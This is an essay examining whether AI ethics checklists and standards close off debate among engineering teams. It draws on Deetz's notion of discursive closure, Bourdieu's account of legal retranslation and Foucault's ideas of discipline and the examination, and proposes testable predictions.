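# Do AI ethics checklists narrow debate? Bourdieu, Foucault and the sociology of standards

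## AI ethics checklists and the claim that they close debate

AI ethics is the study of the harms artificial intelligence systems may do, and of what the people who make and use those systems owe to everyone else. Much of its practical output is written guidance, published by technology companies, government departments, universities and charities. The UK government, for example, has advised its public servants since 2018 to apply a Data Ethics Framework when they plan a new policy or service. Critics often complain that such documents are vague or unenforceable. Some sociologists and scholars of organisations worry instead that a written list of concerns can end discussion of whatever it leaves out. The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu and the French philosopher Michel Foucault each explain how an official vocabulary might have that effect, and a small body of research on AI ethics guidance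 and engineering teams provides some means of checking whether it does.

### From principles to standards

The guidance comes in several forms, which tend to grow out of one another. A principle is a short statement of a value, such as fairness, accountability or transparency. Microsoft counts fairness among its principles for AI, but the principle gives an engineer little help in working out what fairness requires of a hiring model or a speech recogniser. According to Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020), in *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, some organisations wrote more concrete checklists because principles were too abstract to put into practice.

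An AI ethics checklist is a list of questions or steps that a team works through to check an AI system for ethical problems. One example is Madaio, Stark and colleagues' *AI Fairness Checklist*, which Microsoft publishes. Among other things, it has teams consider the demographic groups a system may affect, and people who belong to several groups at once. A product might work tolerably for women and for older people but fail older women, and a team that looked at each group separately would miss the failure.

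An AI ethics toolkit is a collection of resources for ethical review, such as code, worksheets, cards, guides or checklists. IBM's AI Fairness 360, for example, is mostly open-source code that engineers can use to measure and reduce differences in how a model treats different groups. *Seeing Like a Toolkit* (2022) surveys 27 toolkits, and *Putting AI ethics to work* compares practical frameworks with established practice in impact assessment, the study of a project's likely effects. Designers usually intend such resources for many kinds of product. According to Madaio, Chen and colleagues in *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, a particular team may therefore find them too general to use.

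A standard is a written rule or specification that many organisations are supposed to follow in the same way. In 2021, the engineering association IEEE published IEEE 7000, a standard that sets out a process for addressing ethical concerns during system design. Outside bodies usually write standards, whereas a company writes its own code of conduct. For some standards, an independent auditor checks whether the company conforms.

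AI ethics principles are generally being turned into more detailed guidance, although not every principle becomes a standard and many checklists never leave the firm that wrote them. The added detail can limit discussion. Two colleagues can argue for a long time about what fairness covers, but a list of twenty questions about it gives them a point at which they can stop.

### What Deetz meant by discursive closure

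Stanley Deetz, an American scholar of communication in organisations, named this worry "discursive closure" in *Democracy in an Age of Corporate Colonization* (1992). The term means ending or preventing a discussion so that one view stands and equally plausible ones go unheard, "usually to someone's advantage". The idea draws on the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that communication is sound only as long as people can challenge a statement as unclear, untruthful, incorrect or inappropriate. When nobody can challenge a procedure in those ways, people keep repeating it whether or not they would have agreed to it. The textbook chapter *Critical Theory of Communication in Organizations*, from *A First Look at Communication Theory*, explains that Deetz's target was managerialism, a way of thinking that values control above everything else. Deetz did not hold individual managers responsible.

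Deetz described eight moves by which closure happens. Thackaberry (2004), in *"Discursive Opening" and Closing in Organizational Self-Study*, lists them and adds that people can make them deliberately or without noticing. Four bear most directly on checklists, and each has a familiar form at work:

- Disqualification settles who has a right to a genuine say. A manager tells a customer-service worker that only engineers may comment on a product's faults.
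- Naturalisation treats a choice that people made as a fact of nature. A director announces that new technology means redundancies, as though nobody had decided on them.
- Neutralisation presents a judgement of value as if no values had gone into it. A call centre ranks its staff by calls per hour and describes the ranking as objective, though callers may care more about getting the right answer.
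- Topical avoidance keeps a subject out of the conversation. The chair of a meeting goes to the next item whenever somebody mentions pay.

The other four are subjectification of experience (treating a dispute as a difference of personal opinion, so that there is nothing to settle), legitimation (appealing to a higher value that nobody may examine), pacification (seeming to address an issue while steering discussion towards what nobody can change) and meaning denial (conveying something and then denying that one meant it).

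*Technological determinism and discursive closure in organizational mergers* (Leonardi and Jackson, 2004) traces naturalisation through nearly 250 news articles, as well as speeches and press releases, about two American mergers. In one, Qwest, a five-year-old internet company, bought the telephone company US West. US West had 25 million customers and Qwest had none, yet Qwest's technology and culture replaced those of US West, and executives justified the changes as the inevitable course of technology. Leonardi and Jackson conclude that this story performed discursive closure around the mergers, which is a stronger claim than their material allows. Public statements are good evidence that executives presented the changes as inevitable, but groups inside and outside the companies contested both mergers, and a press archive is a poor guide to whether employees stopped arguing.

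Thackaberry's own case is closer to an ethics checklist because it centres on a written list of rules. Fourteen firefighters died on Storm King Mountain in Colorado in 1994, and the official investigation found that they had compromised eight of the US Forest Service's Ten Standard Fire Orders. The agency then commissioned a study of its safety culture, and about a thousand firefighters took part. When the consultants asked them to choose the five most promising remedies, they most often chose a safety culture that "encourages people to think rather than just obey the rules".

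When the consultants turned this into a goal for the agency, they cut the words about obeying rules. Firefighters were now to think "in the context of safe practices, standards, and procedures". The goal came last of 82 in the final report. The consultants considered how many rules a person can hold in mind on a fireline, and recommended a shorter list with stricter enforcement, but they never asked whether a list of military-style orders makes firefighters safer. Thackaberry sees that omission as naturalisation, and sees disqualification in the treatment of the firefighters, who were allowed to comment on the culture but not on the rules.

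Some of this is interpretation. The final report did set out the dispute between those who thought "orders are orders" and those who wanted guidelines, and it criticised managers for using the orders to judge conduct after accidents. Still, the documents show that many people objected to a list and that their objection was reworded as a plan for a better list.

Closure needs a narrow definition, because all discussions end and a team that never stopped talking would never finish a product. Critical scholars in Deetz's tradition regard apparent order in a group as a temporary suppression of conflicting interests, and on that view it is hard to see what agreement would *not* count as closure. A usable test should require a plausible alternative view and some reason to think that something other than a better argument kept it out. Thackaberry helps by reserving the term for the suppression of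 a particular conflict, which an observer can at least look for, and not using it for a general distortion of how a whole organisation communicates.

### The claim as applied to AI

*Power and Play* (Widder, Dabbish and colleagues, 2024) argues that if an AI guideline or standard does not address an ethical issue, people may come to see that issue as "out of bounds for critique". The most important such issue is whether the system should exist. Guidance often aims to help practitioners build better AI systems, so a team can follow it conscientiously and discuss only implementation, without ever asking whether to build the system or what business purpose it serves.

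Widder and colleagues support the claim with earlier work. Research on corporate sustainability standards had argued that such standards legitimise some narrow criticisms and tacitly rule out others. It had also proposed a remedy, a license to critique, meaning the recognised freedom of an organisation's members to question a standard and raise matters it does not list. Greene and colleagues had found that the language of responsible AI directs scrutiny to a system's design and away from business practice. A satire by Keyes and colleagues describes a system that turns old people into "high-nutrient slurry" while being fair, accountable and transparent.

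None of this is direct evidence about what engineers say to each other, because the first argument is an analogy and the second rests on the wording of documents. The satire shows what a set of principles permits, not what a team would tolerate. Presumably everyone in the room would object to the slurry, whether or not a checklist mentioned it. The more worrying omissions are less dramatic ones, where a reasonable person might let the matter drop. Widder and colleagues state the claim as a possibility, which they examined by having three corporate teams and one activist group play a discussion game.

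It is also hard to show that a checklist caused debate to narrow. Widder and colleagues mention two well-known departures from Google. Meredith Whittaker left after organising against military drone work and the company's handling of sexual harassment, and Timnit Gebru left after raising the bias and environmental impact of ever-larger language models. They cite both as signs that technology companies tolerate only some kinds of ethical criticism. But a company can impose such limits without any checklist. If staff at a firm with a checklist raise few objections in a meeting, that alone is weak evidence that the checklist discouraged them, because they may have raised just as few before the firm adopted it.

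### Three things "closing debate" can mean

The claim runs together at least three situations, and evidence for one of them is not automatically evidence for the others.

The claim that checklists close debate can mean that people raise fewer topics. A team member has a concern, sees no place for it on the checklist, and says nothing. To show this, a researcher would compare meetings before and after a team adopts a checklist, or similar teams with and without one, and then interview the members privately to find out what they had held back. The political scientist James Scott, whom Widder and colleagues draw on, distinguished what less powerful people say within earshot of the powerful from what they say offstage. If a checklist widens the gap between the two, it has led people to hold back concerns. Researchers need to track unlisted topics separately, because a simple count of topics would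 mislead if a team that had never discussed ethics raised a dozen new topics with a checklist but stopped mentioning the one that mattered most.

Sources disagree on whether closure includes cases where people know they are keeping silent. The glossary of A First Look at Communication Theory defines closure as the suppression of conflict without employees' realising it. Thackaberry also uses the term for deliberate coercion by managers. The wider usage is better here, because a concern that someone withholds out of fear is just as absent from the meeting.

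The claim can also mean that people raise a topic and colleagues dismiss it. The evidence would be a meeting record in which somebody asks whether the company ought to sell the product to a certain customer, a colleague replies that the question is not part of the review, and nothing further happens. The reason for the refusal matters, because "We can't afford it" may be a bad answer but has nothing to do with a checklist. Deetz's distinction between free expression and voice fits this situation well. People have voice only if the joint decision reflects their interests, and being free to speak, as the firefighters were, does not guarantee that.

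Lastly, closing debate can mean that the topic no longer occurs to anyone. The same glossary includes this possibility when it describes a kind of distorted communication that restricts what can be said "or even considered". This is the most serious form of the claim and much the hardest to establish, because nobody can record a thought that people did not have. The concern would have to be missing from private interviews as well as from meetings. The researcher would also need evidence that the same people raised it before the checklist arrived, or that a comparable team without a checklist raises it readily. Without that comparison, the researcher can't tell whether the team's thinking has narrowed or the team never had the thought. Asking the members about the missing concern directly would also help. If they can explain why they set it aside, they considered it, and debate was not closed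 in this sense.

A firm could protect engineers who are afraid to speak, but protection wouldn't help those who no longer realize there is anything to discuss. They would need to hear from someone outside the team.

### Two rival accounts

Some researchers expect checklists to help workers object. Madaio and colleagues found that some practitioners feared being seen as a "troublemaker" if they pressed fairness issues on their own, and that a checklist might "empower individual advocates" by making those issues legitimate. Other researchers expect checklists and toolkits to change little. Some of them think organisations will adopt these tools in name without changing daily work, while *The ethico-politics of design toolkits* argues that most toolkits rest on too reduced an idea of ethics to bring about much change.

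These accounts make different predictions, but mostly about different topics. If checklists help workers object, the effect should be clearest on the concerns they list. The claim that checklists close debate is about the concerns they leave out. If checklists change little, discussion of both kinds of concern should stay about the same after a team adopts one, and so should the product. A single fairness checklist could quite possibly make it easier to complain about uneven error rates and harder to ask whether the company should sell the system to a police force, without changing what the company ships.

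## Bourdieu on how an official code gains power over a dispute

Bourdieu's *The Force of Law* (1987) describes how people who take a quarrel to court get a decision about something rather different from the quarrel they brought. The essay is about judges and lawyers, but an AI ethics checklist resembles a legal code in that someone writes the categories before other people bring their concerns to it. Police don't enforce a checklist, so any effect it has on a dispute is probably weaker than a court's.

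### Field, symbolic power and doxa

A field, in Bourdieu's sense, is an arena such as law or science, with its own rules, stakes and unequal positions. Richard Terdiman, who translated the essay, compares it to a magnet, because people within its range feel a pull and usually can't say where it comes from. In law, the stake is the right to decide what the law is. Professors want a tidy doctrine and judges want a rule that settles the case before them, so they compete over how to read the same texts. But they agree on what counts as a legal argument, and the field's rules don't allow a judge to justify a ruling by saying that the defendant seemed pleasant.

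Bourdieu thinks that lawyers have interests of their own, which mostly suit powerful people because lawyers tend to come from similar families and schools to theirs. He therefore rejects both the view that law develops by its own logic, whatever happens in society, and the view that it is simply a tool of the ruling class. If AI ethics works in a similar way, a checklist could protect a company from awkward questions even though nobody wrote it for that purpose.

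Symbolic power is the power to have one's categories accepted as legitimate by people who do not see them as an exercise of power. Loïc Wacquant, who wrote a book with Bourdieu, shortens this to "the capacity for consequential categorization" in a dialogue, Wacquant and Akçaoğlu's *Practice and symbolic power in Bourdieu* (2017). Employers and the police will treat a man as a thief if a court convicts him of theft, whereas a neighbour who calls him a thief is only expressing an opinion. According to Bourdieu, symbolic power depends on the complicity of the people subject to it, who mostly don't know they are giving it.

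Doxa is what people take for granted and therefore never argue about. Bourdieu contrasts it with orthodoxy, the official view that people must accept. An orthodoxy has to be stated, so those who dislike it know what they are disagreeing with. A director who forbids staff to discuss the firm's military customers is imposing an orthodoxy, which the staff can still grumble about in private. The choice of customers is a matter of doxa if it has never struck anyone at the firm as an ethical question. In *Classes and Classifications* (1979), Bourdieu describes people who feel a limit but have forgotten that anybody set it. They have learned their place so well that they turn down what others would have refused them anyway, with the thought "that's not for the likes of us".

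An orthodoxy can therefore explain why people keep a concern to themselves, and doxa why it never occurs to them.

### How a grievance becomes a case

Bourdieu's argument begins before a dispute reaches court, because somebody first has to see the situation as an injustice. He draws on "dispute theory", a body of research on how an unnoticed harm becomes a harm that someone names and blames on somebody else. People differ in how readily they do this, since it helps to feel that one has rights. Much of this depends on lawyers. If a tenant's flat is damp, and her landlord ignores her letters and speaks to her with contempt, a lawyer might tell her that the landlord has a legal duty to deal with damp, and so reveal a right she didn't know she had. The same lawyer might tell her that she can't sue over the contempt. Bourdieu calls this a veto on feelings of injustice that rest only on a sense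 of fairness.

If the tenant goes ahead, she accepts that only legal rules can now settle the dispute, and gives up alternatives such as an informal mediator or a direct bargain with the landlord. She also accepts three requirements. The court must reach a fairly clear-cut decision, such as liable or not liable. Her complaint must fit one of the procedural categories the law already recognises, which are few and stereotyped compared with the accusations people make in daily life. Her case must also connect with earlier decisions.

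Her lawyer then rewrites the dispute to meet these requirements. Bourdieu calls this retranslation, which means restating a dispute in an official code's terms and dropping whatever the code cannot express. The damp, the rent and the dates of the letters stay in, because each can serve as a fact or an argument for one side. The contempt drops out because it gives the judge nothing to rule on. Nobody has shown that it didn't happen or didn't matter, and it may have been what upset her most.

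Some words stay the same but change meaning. Bourdieu calls these "false friends". The French *cause*, for example, has a legal sense (a case or lawsuit) quite different from its everyday one. "Fairness" could easily become a false friend in AI ethics. An engineer may use it to mean that a model's error rates are similar across groups, while a job applicant may mean that a person should have read her application.

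From here on, professionals run the dispute. The tenant becomes a client, and her own view of what would be fair no longer counts as a qualified opinion. Bourdieu's best example is the French labour arbitration boards, where people with experience of a trade once settled disputes using simple procedures and a sense of fairness. Well-educated union officials, and lawyers who sympathised with badly placed workers, gradually introduced legal arguments. More of the losers appealed, and the boards had to defer to the appeal courts. Workers and employers then needed lawyers to take part.

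Many union activists responded by learning labour law. According to Bourdieu, this moved the boundary between professionals and laypeople without giving control back to ordinary workers, because the professionals made their practice more technical to keep their monopoly. The example suggests that teaching a whole company the vocabulary of AI ethics won't necessarily give everyone an equal say, if the specialists can adopt a harder one.

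Finally, the court issues a judgment. Legal realists, scholars who study what judges do in practice, had already argued that no two cases are identical, so a judge has to choose whether an old rule covers a new case. Bourdieu agrees and adds that a decision may owe more to the judge's moral outlook than to the rule, yet the judge presents it as the necessary result of texts that everyone accepts. The tenant may therefore lose and believe that the law required this result, even though the judge chose it.

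This is a persuasive account of how legal categories work, but weaker evidence of how much gets lost. Bourdieu draws on other researchers' studies of courts and arbitration boards, but he does not follow a set of grievances from the first private complaint to the judgment and count what disappeared. Retranslation can also help the person who complains, since the tenant might have lived with the damp for years if a lawyer hadn't given her a name for it.

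### The power of form

Part of a judgment's authority comes from the way lawyers write. Bourdieu calls this the power of form, the authority a rule gains from general, neutral wording. Legal writers prefer impersonal constructions, which hide the speaker, and they state what ought to happen as though describing what does happen. They also appeal to standards they assume everyone already accepts, such as "acting as a responsible parent". Checklists are often written the same way. A team told "I want you to document your training data" might ask why, whereas "The team documents its training data" sounds like a description of how competent people work.

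Bourdieu thinks codifying rules has real benefits. Two players who have never agreed on the rules of their game will accuse each other of cheating whenever their understandings differ. If they write the rules down, each can predict what the other will do, and they can check whether they agree. But he thinks people get the full benefit only if they are equally skilled in using the rules. Otherwise, the less skilled have to submit to those who know how to put the rules on their side.

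Bourdieu's most interesting evidence is from Béarn, the part of south-west France where he grew up. He read the customary rules and the records of village meetings for several communities there. By custom, the heads of households had to agree unanimously before a village could act. Majority voting replaced this rule during the French Revolution. He argues that the written rule slowly wore down resistance because it looked like a clearer statement of principles the villagers already followed, although it contradicted them. Majority voting officially allowed a village to split into lasting camps, which the unanimity rule had not. Elected councils then replaced meetings of the people concerned, and through the nineteenth century the councillors mostly approved whatever the unelected prefects proposed.

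The records fit his argument but can't isolate the effect of the wording. The Revolution also brought a new state with the means to enforce its rules, and villagers may have complied for that reason. Still, the case illustrates how an orthodoxy can turn into doxa. People at first resist a rule as an explicit demand, and eventually they regard it as the normal way to hold a meeting.

Bourdieu concedes in a footnote that a code can also make a subject easier to discuss. Laws about homosexuality, he says, made it possible to speak and think about conduct that had been taboo. Peasants who opposed the French Civil Code because it threatened the eldest son's inheritance learned from it about legal procedures they hadn't known existed. So under his theory, a checklist may make the concerns it lists easier to raise.

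### What limits a code's power

According to Bourdieu, an official code has its particular power only as far as people recognise it and it meets, or seems to meet, real needs and interests. Its categories must also fit divisions that already exist in society, so those who write it cannot create whatever divisions they like. Here Bourdieu distances himself from Foucault, some of whose analyses he thinks come close to suggesting that categories produce the social world by themselves.

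For a checklist, the limit means that categories should take hold most easily where they match how a company already divides its work. A checklist that treats accuracy as the engineers' responsibility and the choice of customers as a "business matter" would probably seem sensible at a firm where engineers and salespeople never meet. It might seem absurd at a four-person start-up where the same person trains the model and telephones the customers. A checklist that gave junior engineers a veto over sales would fit the structure of very few companies, and managers would probably ignore it.

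This makes the theory more believable but also harder to test. If the checklist fits limits that already existed, those limits alone may have narrowed the debate. Bourdieu answers that turning a habit into a rule changes it, because a written rule removes exceptions and makes a vague line sharp. Engineers who rarely asked about customers might, after the checklist, be told that the question isn't theirs to ask. On this view, a researcher should expect a checklist to harden an existing limit rather than create a new one.

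### Three predictions for AI ethics checklists

Bourdieu's vocabulary is easy to apply to almost anything. Wacquant complains that many studies merely add it to findings that have nothing to do with Bourdieu's sociology, and Wacquant and Akçaoğlu suggest crossing out every mention of "habitus, capital and field" to see if anything is lost. The claim that every form leaves something out doesn't depend on Bourdieu. The predictions below, which are not his own, are about who can get a concern through and when people will notice that the form has an author.

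**Concerns survive only when credentialed people restate them in the code's terms.** Suppose a company sells software that scores the emotions in call-centre workers' voices. A worker who tries it says that having a machine grade her cheerfulness is humiliating. The checklist has no item for humiliation, but it has one for differences in performance between groups. A data scientist suggests that the software may score some accents wrongly, and the team spends a month fixing that. The worker's concern has survived in a sense, but the team has only made the grading more accurate, and she objected to being graded by a machine at all.

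To test the prediction, a researcher would record who first raised each concern, who restated it, and what the team did about each version. If concerns raised in workers' own words changed the product as often as specialists' versions did, the prediction would be wrong. "Only" is probably too strong, and a tendency would be enough to support Bourdieu. Filling in an AI ethics checklist requires no licence, unlike practising law, so "credentialed" has to mean something looser here, such as having a job title that colleagues respect.

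**A code's effect varies with the standing of those who wrote it and of the speaker.** In *Language and Symbolic Power*, Bourdieu (1991) describes a mayor of Pau who addressed an audience in Béarnais, the local language, at a ceremony for a Béarnais poet. A newspaper reported that the audience was touched by this "thoughtful gesture". A peasant who spoke Béarnais would have earned no such praise. Another man from the region won the most votes in his village but never considered becoming mayor because he "didn't know how to speak", by which he meant French. Bourdieu concludes that the value of what people say depends on who they are, and more so on formal occasions, though people partly escape this among friends.

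On Bourdieu's account, a checklist from a respected professional body should close discussion more firmly than the same list from a junior colleague, so it matters who sits on the committees that write AI standards. An objection to the list should also count for more from a senior researcher than from a contractor, and the gap should be wider in a formal review than in informal conversation. An experimenter could test these predictions by varying the name at the top of a checklist, or by having people of different rank make the same objection. But senior people get more attention in most meetings even without a checklist, so Bourdieu's account gains support only if the checklist changes how much their seniority matters.

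**People who use an official code treat its categories as neutral until a crisis opens them to dispute.** Bourdieu argues that in law, as in medicine and theology, people seldom question the basis of the discipline until something has gone seriously wrong. In his example, all unionized French magistrates belonged to the same union until 1968. Then some newcomers rejected the profession's traditional assumptions about its neutrality and founded a left-wing union. By the professional election of 1986, magistrates were arguing openly about those assumptions. The left-wing union was gaining, the moderate one was shrinking, and a new right-wing association took more than a tenth of the vote.

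By analogy, most users of an AI ethics checklist should describe its categories as common sense until there is a crisis, such as a public scandal or an influx of staff from a different background. After that, they should start asking who chose the categories. The researcher has to decide in advance which events would count as a crisis, because the prediction can't fail if any dispute can be called one afterwards. If users argue about the categories when no such event has occurred, the prediction is wrong.

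### Does the theory leave room for conviction?

Critics object that Bourdieu reduces ethical conviction to a bid for status. If an engineer refuses to work on a weapon, his theory seems to imply that she is seeking her colleagues' respect. The sociologist Léna Pellandini-Simányi argued in 2014 that the problem lies in his concept of symbolic capital, which treats esteem as a form of wealth. If every quality that people admire counts as symbolic capital, any admirable act can look like an attempt to gain it, and no evidence could show that somebody acted on principle.

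Sayer (2009), in *Bourdieu, ethics and practice*, also complains that most of Bourdieu's academic work shows people coping and competing but reveals little about what they think is right. He makes an exception for *The Weight of the World*, which consists mainly of people speaking for themselves. He also thinks Bourdieu makes people too easy to mould, because they may never get used to some things, such as abuse, however early they learn to expect them.

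Sayer takes one of his examples, Huckleberry Finn, from the philosopher Nomy Arpaly. Huck sincerely believes he ought to hand over Jim, an escaped slave, but when the chance comes he can't do it, and he feels guilty for failing. He has completely accepted the official categories and still acts against them, even though no crisis has discredited them. An engineer could feel the same unease about a system that has passed every item on the checklist.

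Bourdieu's own defence is disappointing. In *Practical Reason*, Bourdieu (1998) dismisses the charge of "utilitarianism" as a misreading and suggests that intellectuals resist his kind of analysis because it wounds their idea of themselves as free and disinterested. That may be true of some of them, but it explains the critics' motives without answering their argument, and it is the kind of explanation they were objecting to.

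Bourdieu gives a better reply in *The Force of Law*, where he says that lawyers follow their ethical and political inclinations as well as their financial interests. The lawyers who entered the labour disputes acted partly out of concern for the least favoured workers, but they still helped make it impossible for workers to manage without lawyers. He suggests that such a takeover may work better when nobody intends it. Retranslation therefore doesn't require anyone to seek status. The data scientist who recast the worker's humiliation as a problem with accents may have cared a great deal about her, and may have chosen the only version of her complaint that the team was likely to act on.

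Bourdieu also did not think that people always submit. Fowler (2020), in *Pierre Bourdieu on social transformation*, points out that he consistently claimed to explain change as well as continuity, and had a theory of the religious and secular "prophets" who start symbolic revolutions. Sayer would keep Bourdieu's theory but revise its concept of habitus, the habits of judgment and action that people acquire from their place in society, to include ethical dispositions and leave more room for reflection.

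With that repair, the predictions about restatement and standing are compatible with conviction, because sincere people also have to get their concerns accepted on a form and in a meeting. The prediction about crises needs to be weaker. Even in quiet times, some users will probably doubt a checklist's categories because the categories conflict with something they care about. They may well keep the doubt to themselves, particularly if they are contractors.

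## Foucault on how a discipline decides what can be true or false

The tenant in Bourdieu's account loses part of her complaint because a judge can't rule on contempt. Foucault noticed something similar in science and medicine, where specialists ignore some statements without deciding that they are wrong. He used the word "discipline" in two senses. In a lecture in Paris in December 1970, a discipline is a body of knowledge, such as botany, with rules about what counts as a valid statement. In *Discipline and Punish* (1975), discipline is a set of techniques for observing, ranking and correcting people, such as soldiers and schoolchildren. Both senses are relevant to an AI ethics checklist, because a team may learn from it which concerns count, and managers can use it to monitor the team.

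### What it takes to be botany

Foucault (1972) argues in *The Discourse on Language*, the English version of the lecture, that a statement about plants must meet certain conditions before botanists will treat it as botany. Being true isn't enough, so botany doesn't include everything true about plants. It also contains errors, some of which have been useful.

For Foucault, a discipline can judge a statement true or false only if the statement is about the right kind of object. From the end of the seventeenth century, botanists wrote about a plant's visible structure, its resemblance to other plants and the behaviour of its fluids, but no longer about what it symbolised. The statement also has to use accepted concepts and techniques. In the nineteenth century, blaming an illness on "fermented liquids" no longer counted as medicine, but blaming it on inflammation did, although Foucault thinks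 the two ideas equally metaphorical. Finally, the statement has to fit the kind of theory specialists currently hold. Until the eighteenth century, scholars could respectably search for humanity's original language. By the late nineteenth, linguists regarded the search as a fantasy and didn't think it worth refuting.

In Foucault's account, a statement must meet a discipline's conditions before it can be judged true or false. He describes a statement that meets them as "within the true", a phrase he takes from the historian of science Georges Canguilhem. Specialists can still show that such a statement is an error. He calls statements that fail the conditions "monsters" rather than errors.

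Suppose a team is reviewing a model that decides who gets a loan. The claim that it rejects more women than men may be false, but everyone knows how to check it. If someone objects that a machine has no business judging whether a person can be trusted, loan data can't settle the matter. A colleague might call the objection philosophy without saying that it is false.

### Mendel and Schleiden

Gregor Mendel, a monk in Brno, published a paper on plant hybrids in 1866. He had crossed peas that differed in traits such as round or wrinkled seeds, and counted how many of their descendants showed each trait. The traits reappeared in regular proportions, such as three to one. Nearly all biologists ignored the paper until 1900, when three botanists announced similar results. It soon became a foundation of genetics.

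Foucault says that biologists missed the truth of Mendel's claims because Mendel was talking about a new object. Mendel separated the hereditary trait from the species and from the sex of the parent that passed it on, and followed it through the generations as a statistical pattern. Biologists did not form their concepts this way. The French botanist Charles Naudin had already suggested that hereditary traits were a separate element, but biologists could fit his idea into what they knew, if only as a puzzle. In Foucault's view, they could not do the same with Mendel's idea, so Mendel spoke the truth without being "within the true".

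About thirty years before Mendel, the German botanist Matthias Schleiden denied that plants reproduce sexually. He believed that the tip of the pollen tube, which grows down into the flower, turned into the embryo by itself. Other botanists knew how to argue with him. Giovanni Battista Amici traced the embryo to something already present in the ovule, and Ludwig Radlkofer confirmed this in 1856. Foucault calls Schleiden's mistake "a disciplined error" because it concerned a familiar object that his colleagues could examine by familiar methods.

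Historians have since found that Mendel was less of an outsider than this. Müller-Wille (2018) reviews their work in *Gregor Mendel and the History of Heredity*. Mendel listed his predecessors in the first paragraph of his paper and discussed their experiments at the end. He had learned about probability under the physicist Christian Doppler in Vienna, and he belonged to a society of sheep breeders in a city where people had been discussing inheritance for decades. Nobody else had combined these influences, but few were alien to the science of the time. Recent historians describe many research traditions coexisting in the late nineteenth century, and Müller-Wille warns against exaggerating how coherent the science of any period is.

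Müller-Wille also quotes the statistician Ronald Fisher, who suggested in 1936 that Mendel's first readers found only a repetition of familiar results on hybrids. If so, they mistook his claim for something they already knew, rather than dismissing it as meaningless. A team with a checklist could likewise mistake an unfamiliar concern for a listed one and sincerely believe it had dealt with the concern. This would look more like Bourdieu's retranslation than like Foucault's monsters.

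Foucault's distinction between an error and a monster is still useful, but Mendel's case is poor evidence that a discipline's rules alone can keep out a true statement.

### The examination, the record and the norm

Foucault (1977), in *The means of correct training*, a chapter of *Discipline and Punish*, describes how officers, teachers, doctors and factory owners learned to manage large numbers of people. One of their tools was the norm, a minimum, average or ideal level of performance against which they compared people. A judge decides only whether somebody has broken a law, while a teacher who applies a norm can say how far each pupil falls short. At the École Militaire in Paris, the best pupils wore silver epaulettes, the bad ones wore brown wool, and a "shameful" class wore sackcloth. A pupil could be at fault for being unable to do an exercise, and a common remedy was to make him repeat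 it.

The examination combines this kind of judgement with close observation. In the seventeenth century, physicians still visited hospitals from outside and had little part in running them. The Hôtel-Dieu in Paris required a daily visit from 1661, and in 1771 it gained a resident physician who was available day and night. Doctors now had patients to compare and could rely less on old texts.

Doctors also wrote down what they saw. A patient became a "case", an individual they could describe, measure, compare with others and try to correct. By combining these records, they could work out averages and follow epidemics. Foucault plays on two meanings of "discipline" in arguing that a well-disciplined hospital helped to make medicine a discipline.

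A self-assessment form works in a similar way. A team describes its system, rates it against a series of questions and sends the answers to a reviewer, who can see which teams are behind. A team that does badly on documentation will probably have to write more of it. But the question of whether the system should exist fits awkwardly into this way of judging, because it isn't a shortfall that more work on the system can fix. A concern that the form has no space for may also go unrecorded, and then somebody who reads the forms a year later won't know that anyone raised it.

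Some forms also let teams add up points. Foucault describes a religious order whose pupils could cancel a punishment with points earned for good behaviour. A child with a six-point punishment and a ten-point token kept four points. A company that reduced its ethics form to a total score would similarly let a team offset weak answers on privacy with excellent ones on security. People might then argue about the score when they should be discussing privacy.

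The resemblance is only partial. Foucault's examiners judged individuals, whereas a checklist usually concerns a product. Students at the École des Ponts et Chaussées, the French engineering school, sat sixteen examinations a year, but a team may complete a checklist only once, shortly before launch. A single assessment is closer to the masterwork that proved a guild apprentice had learned his trade, which Foucault contrasts with the modern examination. If nobody reads the completed checklist, there may be no observation. Foucault's account fits best where teams must repeat the assessment and managers compare the results.

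### How disciplines produce things to talk about

Foucault argues that power "produces" things, and he complains that people describe it only as something that excludes, censors or conceals. Regular examination gave doctors cases and averages, and the role of nurse appeared around this time. Constant testing in schools gave rise to a science of teaching. In the lecture, he similarly says that a discipline exists only if people can keep making new statements in it indefinitely. Botanists can disagree about plants for centuries because they agree on what they are studying and how.

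An item on a checklist can have the same effect. A company that adds a question about fairness may soon have several fairness metrics, a specialist who calculates them and a dispute about which is right. It might have had none of these without the question. So a team may argue more than before even though its discussion is closed in Foucault's sense.

Foucault also warns against imagining that a great unspoken truth lies behind the rules and could be set free. If a team threw its checklist away, its members would still follow other rules when they discussed ethics, such as whatever their professional training or the firm's lawyers had taught them to regard as sensible. A researcher can therefore compare a checklist only with the limits a team would have had without it, not with complete openness.

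### Three predictions from Foucault

Foucault did not write about AI ethics, and a checklist has much less influence on its users than a discipline like botany has on botanists. Engineers don't spend years learning to think in a checklist's terms, and many could ignore it without harming their careers. Still, his account leads to three predictions.

We would expect a team with a checklist to treat concerns outside its categories as irrelevant rather than false. For example, someone might object that if a product predicts which employees are about to resign, staff will stop confiding in their managers. A colleague who replies that this didn't happen in a trial is treating the objection as false. A colleague who replies that it isn't a privacy issue, and so doesn't belong in the review, is treating it as irrelevant. A researcher could test the prediction by sorting replies to listed and unlisted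 concerns in this way, with a separate group for replies that mistake an unlisted concern for a listed one. The prediction fails if colleagues argue with unlisted concerns on their merits as often as with listed ones. The researcher would also need to study teams without a checklist, because people in any meeting rule some things out, often rightly.

If Foucault's account applies, a team that adopts a checklist should produce more arguments about the listed topics, more ways to measure them and perhaps new jobs for people who specialise in them. It would be better to count distinct arguments than minutes of discussion, because reading a long checklist aloud takes time even if nobody debates it. If the team ticks every box without further discussion, the view that checklists change little becomes more plausible. More argument about the listed topics wouldn't by itself favour Foucault over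 those who think checklists help workers object, because they expect it too. His account also requires the team to refuse to argue about topics the checklist leaves out.

On Foucault's account, a checklist should close discussion even when its writers mean well or are critical of industry. He compares disciplinary power to a machine that nobody owns and in which even the supervisors are supervised. An activist's checklist could therefore close discussion as effectively as a company's. It would probably include the question of whether to build the system, so a researcher would need to look at what the activist had left out, such as the patients who would go without help if nobody built it. The prediction is wrong if teams drop unlisted concerns only when they use a company's checklist. That result would be less clear if the activist had also told teams to add anything the list had missed,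 because the instruction could explain the difference.

### Radical nominalism

Bourdieu and Foucault largely agree about intentions. Bourdieu thought that sympathetic lawyers could help take labour disputes out of workers' hands without meaning to. But he objected to what he called "radical nominalism", which he saw suggested in some of Foucault's analyses. This is the view that the categories people make produce the social world by themselves, independently of what existed before.

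Bourdieu calls his position "realist nominalism" because he thinks a name has power only if it fits divisions that already exist or are beginning to form. He describes even people who succeed in changing how others see the world as the "recording secretaries" of history more than its midwives.

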